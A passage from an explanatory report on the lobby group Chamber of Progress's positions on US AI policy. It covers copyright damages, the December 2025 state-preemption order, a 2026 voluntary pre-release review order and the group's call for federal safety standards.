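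A month later, in a public comment to the White House science office, the group asked Trump for an executive order. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reported that the group wanted the Justice and Commerce departments to side with AI companies in copyright lawsuits. The departments would argue against very large class actions by authors or artists and against "heavily compounded" damages.

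The damages are large because they are set per work. US law ordinarily allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a class covering 500,000 works, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion. Even a company that expects to win might settle rather than risk losing that much. The group's critics could reply that the sum is so large because the company copied so many works.

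The group's view of copyright law had not changed since its October 2023 comments, but it was now asking the president to involve federal lawyers, after earlier asking the federal government to leave the matter alone. The request also shows that the group was willing to work with Trump where their interests overlapped, although it does not show what the group thought of his revocation of Biden's order.

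### The preemption order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to work towards preempting state AI laws, meaning that federal law or policy would displace them (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Some Republicans in Congress had already tried and failed to attach a moratorium on state AI rules to must-pass bills.

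TechNet called the order an important step and complained of "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements" in the states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also praised Trump, but wanted Congress to write a permanent federal framework. It had good reason to, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and the next president could drop the effort. In Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish*, Weissman condemned the order as a "disgraceful invitation to reckless behavior" and noted that almost no federal AI rules existed to replace state ones.

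No statement by Chamber of Progress on this order has been found. Its campaigns against SB 1047 and SB 53 don't show whether it supports the order, since a group can lobby against a California bill without wanting the federal government to override every state's AI laws.

### Federal review returns in 2026

The Trump administration then moved back towards checking advanced models itself. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly report, says the order created a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. Trump had abruptly pulled an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing. *New AI Executive Order*, by Cooper, Caroline Cease and colleagues (2026), links the final version to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities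 at scale.

The new framework was weaker than Biden's reporting requirement because companies could decline to take part, but stronger because those that agreed would give the government access to a model before releasing it to the public. Biden's order had required developers to provide information but had not set up a review of each release.

Business Roundtable welcomed the June order as "an important step forward in protecting critical infrastructure", a much warmer response than its 2023 one. No statement from Chamber of Progress on the order has been found.

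That month's events bore directly on the group's old objection to licensing. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight", in which the administration also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to advanced models. Although the withdrawal was temporary, it showed that the government can take a model off the market. This makes a voluntary review look less voluntary, since a company might well submit to one for that reason alone.

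Trump continued to present himself as an opponent of limits on AI. On 29 September, as executives who had called for delays gathered in Washington, he promised that the government would not restrict AI development, according to Seattle DJC's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

### The call to the new Congress

On 5 November, after Democrats won a majority in that month's elections, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress hoped for more attention to consumer protection and to access to the benefits of technology once Democrats took over in January.

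The group had already expressed both of those hopes in its May 2023 letter to senators. Its call for safety standards appears to go further, because in 2023 it was much clearer about the safety rules it opposed than about any it would support. By 2026 it had also spent two years fighting California's attempts to regulate the largest models, so asking Congress for standards could be a real change of direction or a way to move the debate to a venue it preferred.

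The group's own document has not been found, so it is unclear what "safety standards" means here. They could be voluntary NIST guidelines, which most of the industry has willingly supported, or binding tests with penalties. It also matters whether they would replace state laws. A single national standard would spare companies the state rules that Chamber of Progress opposed in California, while a federal minimum would let the state keep SB 53 and add to it.
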